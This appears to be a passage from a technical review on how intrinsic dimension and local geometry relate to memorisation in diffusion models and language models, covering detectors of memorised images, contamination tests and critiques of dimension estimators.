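Other experiments show a similar order. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces at first generated nearly identical images, so they can't have been copying their own training sets. The images later diverged as each model began to memorise. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) reports an intermediate stage after 65,000 training steps, when the score had begun to contract more strongly around training images than around unseen ones, but the model didn't yet reproduce any training images.

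### A ratio that falls when data are scarce

In flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, the network learns a velocity that carries each point from random noise to a finished picture. In July 2026, Wang, in *The Geometry of Memorization*, tested how sensitive this process is to small disturbances. He nudged a partly finished picture in a random direction, completed it, and divided the change in the result by the size of the nudge. He took the root mean square of this ratio over many nudges, and then its lowest value over the whole process.

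Wang's spectral collapse ratio M is this lowest value divided by the same quantity for a model trained on plentiful data. He trained three kinds of network on four image datasets, with training sets of 50 to 12,000 images and two runs for each size. M was well below 1 for the smallest training sets and rose to about 1 at 1,000 images.

Wang interprets M² as the fraction of effective dimensions that survive. If a hundred directions respond equally and 75 of them vanish, M is 0.5 and M² is 0.25, the fraction that remain. But M is also 0.5 if all hundred responses halve, even though no direction has vanished. The interpretation therefore holds only if the strongest response stays the same, which Wang assumes but doesn't measure. He also doesn't report how many pictures the models copied, so the experiment links the ratio to the size of the training set, not directly to memorisation.

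The ratio levelled off at 1,000 training images, whereas the dimension of the CIFAR-10 diffusion models was still rising at 50,000. Training length may partly explain the difference. Most of Wang's networks processed about half a million images, counting repeats, while the diffusion models processed 64 million. A network trained briefly may not have time to memorise even a small dataset.

### Stopping early, architecture and prompts

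The empirical score doesn't depend on training time, so a theory based on it can't predict the effect of stopping early. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe experiments in which the time needed to produce good pictures hardly depended on the number of training images, while the time before memorisation grew in proportion to that number. Doubling the dataset would then double the time before memorisation starts, a much larger benefit than the logarithm in the critical condition implies.

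The network's design and size also matter. A convolutional network applies the same operation to every small patch of an image, so it can't represent the empirical score of whole images. According to *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, such a network can produce new images as mosaics of patches from different training images. This is also a kind of partial copying, but the model needn't lose any directions of variation to do it. In the simple networks studied in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (2025), memorisation disappeared when the training examples outnumbered the hidden units.

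It is also unclear which noise levels matter most in practice. In the theory, the final collapse happens at very low noise, but *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) finds that the risk of memorisation is greatest at medium noise. At low noise, the noisy training images cover so little of the space that the network learns little about the regions between them.

Text prompts can bypass this gradual process. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) proves that if a model fits a prompt and its image closely enough, its prediction can match that image at the first step, when the picture is still pure noise. The proof assumes that the model makes the best possible predictions for its training data. When a caption belongs to only one training image, the weighted average in the empirical score is that image at every noise level, so the model has no directions to lose.

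## Detecting memorised images from local geometry

If a diffusion model has few directions of variation around the pictures it has memorised, a low estimated dimension should reveal a copy without searching the training set. Several papers from 2026 test this idea or a similar one. Some of their signals count directions, and others measure sharpness, or how steeply the model's probability falls away around a picture. Both kinds are measured on the pictures a model can produce near a given one or, for Stable Diffusion, on their compressed codes.

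### Counting the free directions

The estimator that Osada proposes counts the free directions, in which the score's pull is close to 0 on the scale from 0 to 1. It reads the pulls from the Hessian of the log-density, which is the same table as the Jacobian of the score. Each direction contributes

count = 1 / (1 + (pull / 0.1)⁴)

and the estimated dimension is the sum of the counts. A pull of 0.01 counts as 0.9999, a pull of 0.1 as 0.5 and a pull of 1 as 0.0001.

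FLIPD also uses the pulls, but it adds them up, so small errors accumulate. Suppose the pull should be 1 in each of 3,000 directions, but the learned score gives 0.98. The sum is then wrong by 60 dimensions, whereas Osada's count changes by less than 0.1. On nine artificial datasets with between 100 and 3,072 coordinates, the new estimator was off by an average of 6.6 dimensions, compared with 307 for FLIPD. FLIPD was slightly more accurate on three of the flat datasets.

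Finding every eigenvalue of a table with 3,072 rows and columns would be slow, so Osada estimates the sum from about 40 products of the table with vectors, starting from eight random ones. On data with 784 coordinates, this took about 1.2 seconds, while calculating FLIPD exactly took 120 seconds. A version of FLIPD that also used eight random vectors was about as fast, but its average error rose above 12 dimensions on shapes with at most three dimensions.

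### A test with equally complex pictures

Simple pictures also have low dimension, so a detector could appear to find copies when it only finds plain backgrounds. Osada used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 to generate 200,000 pictures, shortlisted those most similar to training images, and identified 126 copies by eye. To control for simplicity, Osada compared the copies only with pictures whose compressed file size was within 1,992 bits of the copies' average. The two groups' file sizes overlapped heavily, but their estimated dimensions were clearly separated.

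The usual measure of such a separation is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen copy has a lower estimated dimension than a randomly chosen other picture. Guessing gives 50%. Osada's estimator reached 99.87%, so it ranked about one pair in 770 in the wrong order.

The groups were matched on file size, so a difference in file size can't explain this result. But file size is only a rough measure of complexity, and the groups could differ in other ways, such as the kinds of object they show. Several of the 126 pictures may also copy the same training image, and so would not be independent tests. Osada scored no other detector on these pictures, so the result doesn't show that a dimension count works better than a simpler signal.

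A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because copies are rare. If 126 of 200,000 images are copies, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 120 correct alarms and 2,000 false ones. Researchers therefore often also report the share of memorised images a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of the others.

### Finding the copied part of a picture

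A single dimension for a whole picture does not show which part is copied. For example, two pictures of 64 × 64 pixels might each have 64 free directions. In one, these directions change the pose or the lighting across the whole picture. In the other, they change only one patch of 8 × 8 pixels, and the remaining 4,032 pixels are copied from a training image.

*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* therefore measures the curvature of the log-density separately at each position in the picture. High curvature means that the model allows little variation there, but this can happen without copying, for example when a prompt specifies a black background. In Stable Diffusion, raw curvature was only slightly better at finding copied regions than marking the entire picture as copied.

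The remedy is to subtract the curvature of a baseline that fits the training data less tightly. The baseline can be the same model without the prompt or a less-trained version of the model. A less-trained version has already learned that a black background is black, so its curvature there is about the same as the fully trained model's and cancels. In a copied region, further training has increased the curvature, so the difference stays large.

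A small experiment supports this account. The researchers trained a diffusion model on 10,000 points in a plane, 99.5% of them scattered around a line and the rest packed tightly around one outlying spot. The curvature on the line soon levelled off at its correct value. At the outlying spot it was still rising after 60,000 updates, although the model had been producing points there since at least update 20,000.

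The main test used prompts that Webster had found to trigger memorised images, 500 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 219 for v2.1. Each signal was averaged over the image and over four generations per prompt. The less-trained baselines were versions 1.1 and 2.0.

| Signal | AUROC, v1.4 | Caught at 1% false alarms, v1.4 | AUROC, v2.1 | Caught at 1% false alarms, v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature alone | 86.1% | 8.2% | 77.5% | 0% |
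| Curvature minus no-prompt baseline | 99.7% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Curvature minus less-trained baseline | 98.9% | 90.0% | 99.6% | 96.3% |
| Squared score difference, no-prompt baseline | 99.7% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Squared score difference, less-trained baseline | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 96.8% |

The squared score difference with the no-prompt baseline is the squared length of the guidance vector, which Wen and colleagues had already used as a detector. The researchers measure this length at the last step of generation. They prove that its square, averaged over the prompts that could go with a noisy picture, equals the curvature difference. So the guidance vector may work as a detector partly because subtracting a baseline removes the effect of simple content.

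The curvature differences were usually better than the score differences at locating the copied region. Accuracy here is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. For partly copied pictures from v1.4, the average was 0.92 with the less-trained baseline, 0.75 for an earlier method based on the network's attention to the prompt, and 0.56 for marking the whole picture as copied. Estimating the curvature difference with 16 random vectors added 0.4 to 0.8 seconds to the 1.1 seconds needed to generate a picture. A single random vector added 0.05 seconds or less and was nearly as accurate.

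These numbers come from a narrow set of images. About 85% of the memorised prompts for v2 begin with "Shaw Floors", a flooring brand, and many of the resulting pictures contain large plain floors. The overlap also depends on the baseline, falling from 0.92 to 0.88 when the more fully trained version 1.2 replaced version 1.1.

### Locating copies without a baseline

Some models have no prompt to remove, and developers rarely release earlier versions. *JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to tell copied regions from smooth ones. It uses how the model's estimate of each clean pixel depends on all the noisy pixels. This dependence can be written as one row of weights per clean pixel.

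Suppose a picture contains a plain wall of 100 pixels. A good denoiser estimates each pixel by averaging all 100, so each pixel's own weight is 0.01 and each row of weights adds up to 1. If the wall is copied from memory, the estimate does not depend on the noisy input, so every weight is 0. Curvature at a single position depends only on the pixel's own weight, and 0.01 is hard to distinguish from 0, whereas row sums of 1 and 0 are easier to tell apart.

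Trained networks behaved roughly like this. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the median row sum was 0.88 in ordinary pictures and 0.41 inside copied regions. For partly copied pictures, the row sums gave an average overlap of 0.97 with the true region, compared with 0.90 for the best difference method in the same test. The calculation needs only eight extra evaluations of the network and no random vectors.

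A row sum measures how an estimate responds when the whole input shifts by the same amount, so it tests only one direction per colour or code channel and doesn't count dimensions. It still locates copies well, which suggests that this task doesn't require a full dimension count.

The row sums had no clear advantage for deciding whether a prompt is memorised at all. With v1.4, they reached an AUROC of 96.0% and caught 87.7% of memorised prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. In the same comparison, curvature without subtraction reached 98.2% and 93.8%, far better than in the table above. Mahajan and colleagues had used a separate set of labelled examples to choose the denoising step and the way of summarising each picture, instead of always averaging at the last step. Curvature can therefore be useful in Stable Diffusion even without baseline subtraction.

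Improving on curvature alone was more important in a model without prompts. Mahajan and colleagues trained one on 70,000 faces after watermarking 10% of them and adding 100 copies each of 20 others. At a 1% false-alarm rate, curvature alone detected only 31% of memorised samples. The row sums detected 95%, and subtracting the curvature of an earlier checkpoint detected all of them.

### The direction of the guidance vector

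Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, add information about direction to the length of the guidance vector. At high noise, the log-density curves about equally in all directions, and length summarises it well. At low noise, the log-density is anisotropic, meaning it curves much more in some directions than in others, and the lengths for memorised and ordinary prompts overlap more.

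They therefore combine the length at high noise with the angle, at low noise, between the guidance vector and the score without the prompt. If the model has memorised an image, both vectors should point towards it late in generation, so the angle should be small. They don't have to generate an image, because they only give the network pure noise twice, labelled once as very noisy and once as nearly clean. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion v1.4 with one noise sample per prompt.

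| Signal | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Seconds for 10 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance vector length | 97.6% | 89.6% | 0.4 |
| Sharpness measure of Jeon and colleagues | 98.7% | 90.8% | 5.4 |
| Length and angle combined | 99.4% | 93.5% | 1.1 |

With four noise samples per prompt, the combined signal caught 98.4% of memorised cases and the sharpness measure caught 98.2%. On version 2.0, the sharpness measure had a slightly higher AUROC. The main advantage of the combined signal is therefore its speed.

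The theory behind the angle is weaker than the results. Asthana and Belagiannis prove that the two vectors must point in similar directions, but they assume that the main part of the guidance vector is already nearly parallel to the score computed without the prompt. Their theorem also applies to real images with little noise, whereas the detector receives pure noise with a false label. The comparison did not include a dimension estimate.

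### Dimension estimates against sharpness

*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* compares the two kinds of signal directly. The researchers trained models on 4,096 small pictures of faces, each with 1,024 coordinates, and tested every detector on 1,000 generated pictures. They counted a generated picture as memorised if it was much closer to its nearest training image than to the second nearest.

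Their own detector, Jacobian Effective Rank (JER), is essentially the participation ratio of the pulls. With pulls of 1, 1 and 0, JER is 4/2 = 2, the number of closed directions, which leaves one free direction out of three. Because JER counts closed directions instead of free ones, a memorised picture should have a high value. If the learned pulls are all 2% too small, JER stays the same because the error cancels. One or two random vectors are enough to estimate JER.

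| Signal | AUROC, diffusion | AUROC, rectified flow | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the score | 86.0% | 78.3% | 0.012 s |
| FLIPD | 84.5% | 72.0% | 0.042 s |
| Normal-bundle method | 90.2% | 76.0% | 0.92 s |
| JER | 95.6% | 87.0% | 0.06–0.07 s |
| Full set of pulls at nine steps | 82.3% | 91.2% | about 40 s |

Rectified flow is a form of flow matching that trains on straight paths from noise to image. The length of the score is the simplest measure of sharpness, and it beat FLIPD on both models with less than a third of the compute. The normal-bundle method beat score length on one model and lost to it on the other, and took over 70 times as long. JER clearly beat score length on both. Whether a dimension count was better than sharpness depended on how the researchers calculated it.

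JER caught 90% of the diffusion model's copies and the normal-bundle method caught 45%, a wider gap than in AUROC. AUROC is the fairer comparison, because JER's threshold also produced more false alarms, 11% against 5%. The test used only small pictures of faces and didn't include Osada's estimator.

### Raising the alarm before the picture is finished

The detectors above that examine finished pictures run too late to prevent a copy, which may be determined much earlier. In the same experiments on faces, the network became far more sensitive in one direction than in any other at a certain stage of generation, and more strongly so for pictures that turned out to be memorised. After that stage, disturbing a memorised picture had much less effect on the result. Reversing the part of each update that lay along this direction cut the share of memorised pictures from 51.6% to 7.6% in the diffusion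 model.

Checking at every step increases the chance of a false alarm. With 18 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 60% of harmless pictures would trigger at least one false alarm. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* for a diffusion model that was trained on CIFAR-10 and generates a picture in 18 steps.

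They first trained a small network to compute a memorisation score at each step from the measurements so far. They then ran it on 383 harmless pictures that it hadn't seen in training and recorded the highest score each one reached at any step. The alarm threshold is the 365th smallest of these 383 scores. A new harmless picture is equally likely to take any of the 384 places in the ranking, and it triggers an alarm only in the top 19, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole process is at most 19/384, just under 5%.

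The guarantee holds whatever the measurements are, so a dimension estimate could be used. Jing and colleagues instead used a measure of sharpness, the sum of the diagonal entries of the network's Jacobian, and a measure of how unevenly an internal layer responds to the picture. With a 5% limit, the two versions caught 99.8% and 99.6% of memorised pictures, and wrongly flagged 4.4% and 5.0% of the others. On average, they flagged pictures at about the noise level of step 8 or earlier.

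These rates apply to clear cases. Jing and colleagues counted a picture as memorised if its similarity to a training image was above 0.9 and as harmless if it was below 0.5. They left out everything in between, which could include many partial copies. The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed copies, and it holds only if new harmless pictures come from the same source as the 383 used to set the threshold.

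### Whether dimension adds anything

Sharpness signals detect memorisation well, but the score explodes near ordinary pictures too, so the explosion alone does not identify a memorised one. The squared length of the score is about (D − d)/σ², which grows without limit as the noise level σ goes to zero whenever the dimension d is below the ambient dimension D. A memorised picture has a larger D − d, the number of closed directions. With a perfect score and almost no noise, the dimension and the length of the score therefore carry the same information.

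They differ at the noise levels that detectors use. At a noise variance of 0.01, a direction in which the data have variance 0.01 has a pull of 0.5, and one with variance 0.0001 has a pull of 0.99. Osada's formula counts both directions as closed, but summing the pulls distinguishes them. Sharpness can therefore track a model's tightening around a picture it already copies, as it did at the outlying spot in the plane. However, any error in the overall size of the score also changes the sharpness, while it has little effect on Osada's count or JER.

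There is little evidence that dimension improves detection in text-to-image models. Differences in score or curvature already detect nearly all the known memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion, and Ross and colleagues found the guidance vector a stronger signal than FLIPD. The case for using dimension is stronger in models without prompts, which have no guidance vector to measure. JER outperforms the length of the score in these models, which suggests that a count of dimensions can add useful information, provided that errors in the size of the score don't distort it.

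## Language models: which texts are memorised

In language models, researchers measure the dimension of activation vectors, not of the outputs a model can produce. The main result in favour of the claim is that models are more likely to memorise passages whose activation vectors have low dimension, at least when the training data contain few copies of them. However, the researchers measured dimension in a different model from the ones that memorised the passages.

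### Two clouds of points

The points can be the vectors of all the tokens in one passage or the last-token vectors of many passages. The dimension of the first set describes how varied the passage is internally, and the dimension of the second describes how the passages differ from one another. In the second set, the local dimension at one point describes how varied the most similar passages are. Researchers choose the last token because, in models that process text from left to right, only its vector can depend on the whole passage.

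A passage can have a low dimension by one method and a high dimension by the other. If a page repeats one sentence thirty times, its tokens form tight clusters, so their dimension is low. But the single point for the whole page could lie among points for other texts that vary in many ways, which would make its dimension high. Both dimensions also depend on the scale of measurement, because a model can only receive finitely many texts of a given length and the points are therefore isolated.

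### Privacy policies and travel writing

Stefan Arnold used token clouds in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*. He took 1,000 passages of 150 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and grouped them by how many exact copies of each the Pile contains. He gave the start of each passage to four models of the GPT-Neo family, with roughly 0.1, 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. He counted a passage as memorised if the model, always choosing the most probable next token, reproduced the rest word for word.

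He estimated the dimension of each passage with TwoNN. An extract from a website's privacy policy had a dimension of 2.08, while a travel description of hippos, crocodiles and a lakeside town had one of 9.07. The link with memorisation depended on the number of copies and the size of the model.

| Copies in the Pile | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Less memorisation at higher dimension | Less memorisation at higher dimension |
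| 10–99 | Slightly more memorisation at higher dimension | Less memorisation at higher dimension, but a weaker effect |
| 100–999 | Almost no relationship | Almost no relationship |

Arnold suggests that small models memorise the more complex passages because they can't compress them well. With hundreds of copies, memorisation levels off, and the number of copies and the size of the model matter much more than dimension.

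The slight reversal in small models could be due to chance. Arnold divided the passages into 25 bins by dimension and plotted the average memorisation rate in each. If the three duplication groups are equal in size, a bin contains about 13 passages, and one more memorised passage raises its rate by 7.5 percentage points. He doesn't give correlations or significance tests. The downward trend for rare passages is more convincing because it appeared at every model size. However, the results for all four models come from the same passages, so they aren't independent.

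### What the dimension of a passage reflects

The vectors came from BERT, a separate language model, so a passage's dimension would be the same if GPT-Neo had never trained on it. The experiment can show that some kinds of text are easier to memorise, but not that GPT-Neo's own representation of a passage loses dimensions when the model memorises it.

Even as a property of the text, dimension is hard to separate from genre. Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues found in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) a dimension of about 8 for scientific prose, 9 for encyclopedic text and 10.5 for creative and opinion writing. A formal tone, report templates and statistics lowered the dimension, while emotion, narrative and a personal voice raised it. Formulaic writing is also easier to continue by guessing, and Arnold didn't correct for this by testing similar passages the models had never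 seen.

Near-duplicates are another possible explanation. Many websites use almost the same privacy policy with a different company name. Such a policy may have few exact copies in the Pile even though a model was trained on nearly identical wording thousands of times. Arnold counted only exact copies, and he acknowledges that near-duplicates account for most of the memorised content in large collections. Low dimension among the passages he classed as rare could therefore partly be a sign of greater exposure.

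The small number of points also adds random error, but for 150 independent points this is about 8% of the dimension, far too little to explain the gap between 2 and 9. Repeated wording could have a larger effect. Suppose a ten-dimensional passage contains eight words that each occur twice, and the two vectors for each word are half as far apart as either is from its next nearest neighbour. The TwoNN estimate then falls from 10 to about 6, unless the calculation leaves out the largest ratios. Since repetition also makes a passage easier to continue, it could produce some of the correlation by itself.

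### The memorising model's own activations

No one appears to have tested the claim directly in language models. A direct test would compare the dimension of a model's own activations on text it has memorised with their dimension on matched text it has not memorised.

Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*. They took the last-token vectors of short excerpts from the Pile in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Pythia, Qwen and Apertus). For each of 2,000 excerpts, they found the 1,000 nearest points in a fixed set of 15,000 others and estimated how many directions those neighbours spread over. Smaller neighbourhoods gave less stable estimates, so "local" here means a fifteenth of the reference set.

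Domenichelli and colleagues compared 2,000 excerpts from the portion of the Pile used to train Pythia with 2,000 from the held-out test portion. The local dimensions had similar distributions, so inclusion in the training data had no obvious effect on this measure. But a model memorises only some of its training text, and a difference limited to the memorised excerpts might barely change the average. If Pythia had memorised 1% of the training excerpts, and their local dimension was 5 lower than the others', the average would fall by only 0.05.

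Each excerpt's neighbourhood also consists entirely of other excerpts. A low local dimension means that texts similar to the excerpt vary in few ways, and memorising the excerpt needn't change this.

Predictability would complicate a direct test. In the middle layer, texts that a model predicted badly tended to have a higher local dimension, with rank correlations of 0.37 for Pythia, 0.49 for Qwen and 0.16 for Apertus. A model predicts memorised text well, so such text might have a low dimension simply because it is predictable. Excerpts with many common nouns and long words, as in technical writing, also tended to have low dimension, while narrative passages with more pronouns and verbs tended to have high dimension. In the middle layers, 46 features such as these accounted for 44–55% of the variation between excerpts. A fair comparison of memorised text with other text would therefore have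 to match the two on style as well as on the number of copies.

Some of the material for a direct test already exists. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) collected four groups of 32 passages for Pythia models of several sizes. Two groups contain passages the model had memorised, one with at most five copies in the training data and one with more. The other two are controls, containing passages with the same ranges of copies that the model had not memorised. The researchers removed code and passages with repeating sequences, which would also remove some of the texts most likely to distort a dimension estimate.

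Eichin and colleagues used these groups to study gradients, not dimension. Groups of 32 are too small to estimate each group's dimension reliably, but the method of Domenichelli and colleagues would give a separate estimate for each passage. The memorised groups would also need checking. When Eichin and colleagues ran the models on passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised, 10–20% of the passages failed the word-for-word test, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

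### Dimension during training

Other researchers have tracked how dimension changes as a language model trains, and their results don't support a simple link between memorisation and low dimension. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective rank of last-token vectors from web text in two model families, Pythia and OLMo. The effective rank collapsed early in training, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again.

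In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, memorisation peaked towards the end of the growth phase. It then levelled off or declined slightly as the effective rank fell, while accuracy on questions requiring longer context continued to improve. This pattern resembles the one in the arithmetic networks, where dimension was high during memorisation and fell with generalisation.

Li and colleagues defined memorisation differently from Arnold. They predicted each next token by finding the longest preceding phrase that also occurs in the training data and counting which tokens follow it there. They measured memorisation as the rank correlation between these predictions and the model's. About 89% of the matching phrases had five tokens or fewer, so a high score means that the model has learned which short phrases are common, not that it can reproduce whole passages.

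Effective rank could also fail to reflect the directions that store a particular passage. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten highest-variance directions in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on science questions fell from 84% to 23%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 85%. Lower-variance directions can therefore contain most of the useful information, and memorised text might depend on them too.

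In *Less is More*, Ruppik and colleagues studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They pooled token vectors from thousands of texts and estimated the local dimension around each vector. After they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 10,000 examples from a dialogue dataset, the average local dimension on those dialogues fell by 1.19 standard deviations. On Wikipedia and Reddit text, it changed by 0.1 or less.

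The dimension also fell by a similar amount on unseen dialogues from the same dataset. The change therefore reflects familiarity with a type of text and can't be used to identify which dialogues the model has memorised. Ruppik and colleagues leave detecting training data to future work.

They also trained BERT to recognise emotions in dialogue. The average local dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first epoch, then rose to about 8 over the later epochs as the model overfitted and its loss on new examples increased. The dimension had also risen with overfitting in the image classifiers trained on wrong labels, and the rise again appeared on both training and unseen examples. While overfitting, the model still got better at recognising rare emotions, even as its frequency-weighted score declined.

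### Recognising training texts from activations

Test questions that appear in a model's training data can inflate its score, a problem researchers call contamination. Several papers from 2026 test whether training on a text leaves a detectable trace in the model's activations, but they don't estimate dimension.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained linear classifiers to separate texts in a model's training data from other texts. On Wikipedia text, with the model Qwen2-7B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 78%. The texts outside the training data were also more recent, but this may not explain the whole result, because the classifier did much better than one given only the words. On two sets of examples from a later training stage of another model, Tülu 3, the other texts were held out from the same datasets, and the AUROC was only 55% and 61%.

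Braun (2026) explains in *Excess Separability* why such differences matter. A classifier will use anything that separates two groups, including topic and style, so a fair test needs groups that someone reading only the texts couldn't tell apart. Braun found no sign of contamination in four comparisons of well-matched texts from the Pile, or in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One result initially looked significant (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 when he allowed for uncertainty in his correction for surface differences.

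In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) studied contamination from reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards good answers. They removed key information from a mathematics problem and measured how the activations changed in every layer, compared with those changes for similar problems. They also measured how much the activations varied when they reworded the problem. The table compares a score combining both measurements with the best method that used only the model's outputs.

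| Model | AUROC from activations | Best AUROC from outputs | Caught from activations at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus | 63% | 70% | 19% |
| LIMR | 80% | 73% | 46% |
| OLMo | 54% | 50% | 4% |

Each result is based on 30 problems from the model's training data and 30 from a 2026 mathematics competition that weren't in the training data, so the standard error of an AUROC near 63% is about 7 percentage points. The two sets also differ in source and date, so by Braun's standard the test can't separate the effect of memorisation from the effects of those differences.

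One of the three measures, "directional collapse", is the cosine of the angle between the change for the original problem and the average change for similar problems. A cosine of 1 means that these two changes point the same way, but the individual changes for the similar problems could still spread over many directions around their average. Despite its name, the measure therefore provides no evidence that memorised problems have a lower dimension.

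### Dimension and correct answers

If low dimension went with high accuracy, one might try to use dimension to tell whether a model had worked out its answers or memorised them. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) tested 28 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and estimated the dimension of the last-token vectors at each layer. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, though the vectors had 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Dimension typically rose to a peak in the middle layers and fell towards the output.

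In the LLaMA family, lower dimension in the final layer tended to go with higher accuracy, but the strength of the correlation varied greatly between datasets. When Joshi and colleagues included every model that beat the baseline accuracy, the correlation disappeared. Ansuini and colleagues found a strong correlation across image classifiers, stronger than any found in these language models.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't identify memorised answers, because each dimension describes a model's representations of a whole set of questions, not of a single answer. The final representations may also be equally compact whether a model has memorised the answers or works them out, since either way it must choose from the same few options, such as A, B, C or D. Joshi and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt also lowered the final-layer dimension, although a prompt doesn't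 change the model's weights, where a memorised answer would be stored.

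## Whether the estimates measure dimension, and what can be read from them

Most estimates of dimension in hidden layers depend on the distances between neighbouring points. Schulte and Rügamer argued at AISTATS 2026 that these estimates don't track the true dimension of a network's representations, and don't even underestimate it consistently. If so, a low estimate for memorised examples doesn't establish that their representations have a low dimension.

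### Why a layer can't add dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer use "true dimension" to mean the limit of the local intrinsic dimension as the neighbourhood shrinks, which mathematicians call the pointwise dimension. The pointwise dimension at a given point is d if a random point lies within a small distance r of it with probability about r^d.

The argument applies to any layer that is a Lipschitz map, which means there is a fixed number L such that two inputs at distance r always produce outputs at most Lr apart. L can be very large, but the same L must work for every pair of inputs. The proof that such a layer can't raise the dimension has four steps.

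1. Suppose the layer turns input x into output y. Every input within distance r of x then produces an output within distance Lr of y.
2. A random output is therefore at least as likely to lie within Lr of y as a random input is to lie within r of x.
3. If the dimension at x is d, the second probability is about r^d. Writing s for Lr, a random output lies within s of y with a probability of at least about (s/L)^d.
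4. If the dimension at y were a larger number e, that probability would be about s^e, so s^(e−d) would have to be at least 1/L^d. But s^(e−d) shrinks to zero with s, while 1/L^d stays fixed, so this is impossible for small s.

For instance, when d = 2, e = 3 and L = 10, step 4 holds only if the distance s is at least 0.01.

Linear and convolutional layers, ReLUs, pooling and the usual rescaling steps are Lipschitz, and so is any sequence of them. Attention, which combines information from different tokens in a transformer, is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded. Discontinuous steps, such as sending an input to the few subnetworks that score highest, are not Lipschitz. These exceptions probably don't matter much. A layer that switches between finitely many Lipschitz maps can't add dimensions either, because each piece of its output has at most the dimension of the inputs that produced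 it, and joining the pieces adds no dimensions.

### Estimates that rise anyway

In image classifiers, the estimates rise steeply across the early layers. Measuring each category separately didn't remove the rise, so it doesn't come from mixing several manifolds. Schulte and Rügamer also found an early rise in three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B), using Gride on the last-token vectors of 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia.

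The true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next, so when the estimates rise, their error must have changed. This undermines the common defence of treating the estimates as lower bounds and interpreting only their rises and falls.

The error in an estimate can change from layer to layer. Suppose 1,000 points are scattered over a strip 1,000 units long and 0.1 wide. Neighbours are typically about one unit apart, so the strip looks like a line, and TwoNN gives about 1. If a layer multiplies the width by 10,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension was 2 before and after. The random brightness that Ansuini and colleagues added to handwritten digits had the opposite effect and lowered the estimate. A rise across early layers may therefore mean that the estimate for the input was too low, rather than that the later ones are too high.

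The same reasoning applies to the network that Ansuini and colleagues trained on shuffled labels. The estimated dimension of its representations grew through the later layers, although the true dimension can't have grown. The growth in the estimates still distinguished this network from the one trained on correct labels, so it may be a useful sign of memorisation.

### Why text has dimension zero

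The conflict is sharper for language models. A model's vocabulary is finite, so all possible prompts could in principle be listed, and each position in each prompt gives one vector. If a vector occurs with probability c above zero, the probability of landing in a neighbourhood around it is at least c, however small the neighbourhood. In one or more dimensions, that probability would shrink to zero as the neighbourhood shrank. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the true dimension is zero in every layer. This applies to both memorised and unmemorised text, so the two cannot differ in true dimension.

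Taken literally, the argument would also apply to stored images, because each pixel has a limited number of possible values. Schulte and Rügamer reject this, arguing that light varies continuously and that the steps between pixel values are a by-product of digital storage. We can imagine a smooth blend of two photographs, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Their view of what the data represent is reasonable, but it isn't part of the proof.

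Memorised examples raise a related problem for any kind of input. A trained network has memorised a fixed set of training examples, and nobody can draw more of them to see what shape they would fill in. A finite set has dimension zero, so "the dimension of the memorised examples" must refer either to a larger set they represent or to how they are arranged at the scale of the distances between them.

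This problem mostly doesn't arise with image generators. The pictures a generator can produce near a memorised one can form a continuous set, and researchers can estimate the dimension of that set from the score or the Jacobian without using neighbours. The layer argument doesn't apply to these estimates, though they have their own errors.

### What moves the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer tracked other properties of the last-token vectors from layer to layer to find out what the estimates respond to. Two of these properties couldn't explain the changes in the estimates. The number of coordinates was 4,096 in every layer, and the average cosine similarity between prompts barely changed, staying at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia.

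In the early layers, the distance to the first neighbour and the distance to the 64th grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratio towards 1 and raised the estimate. Had they grown by the same factor, the ratio and the estimate would have stayed the same. For example, if every point's first two neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.1, the TwoNN formula gives a dimension of 10.5. Doubling both distances leaves the estimate unchanged, but adding 1 to each gives 2.0 and 2.1 and raises the estimate to 20.5.

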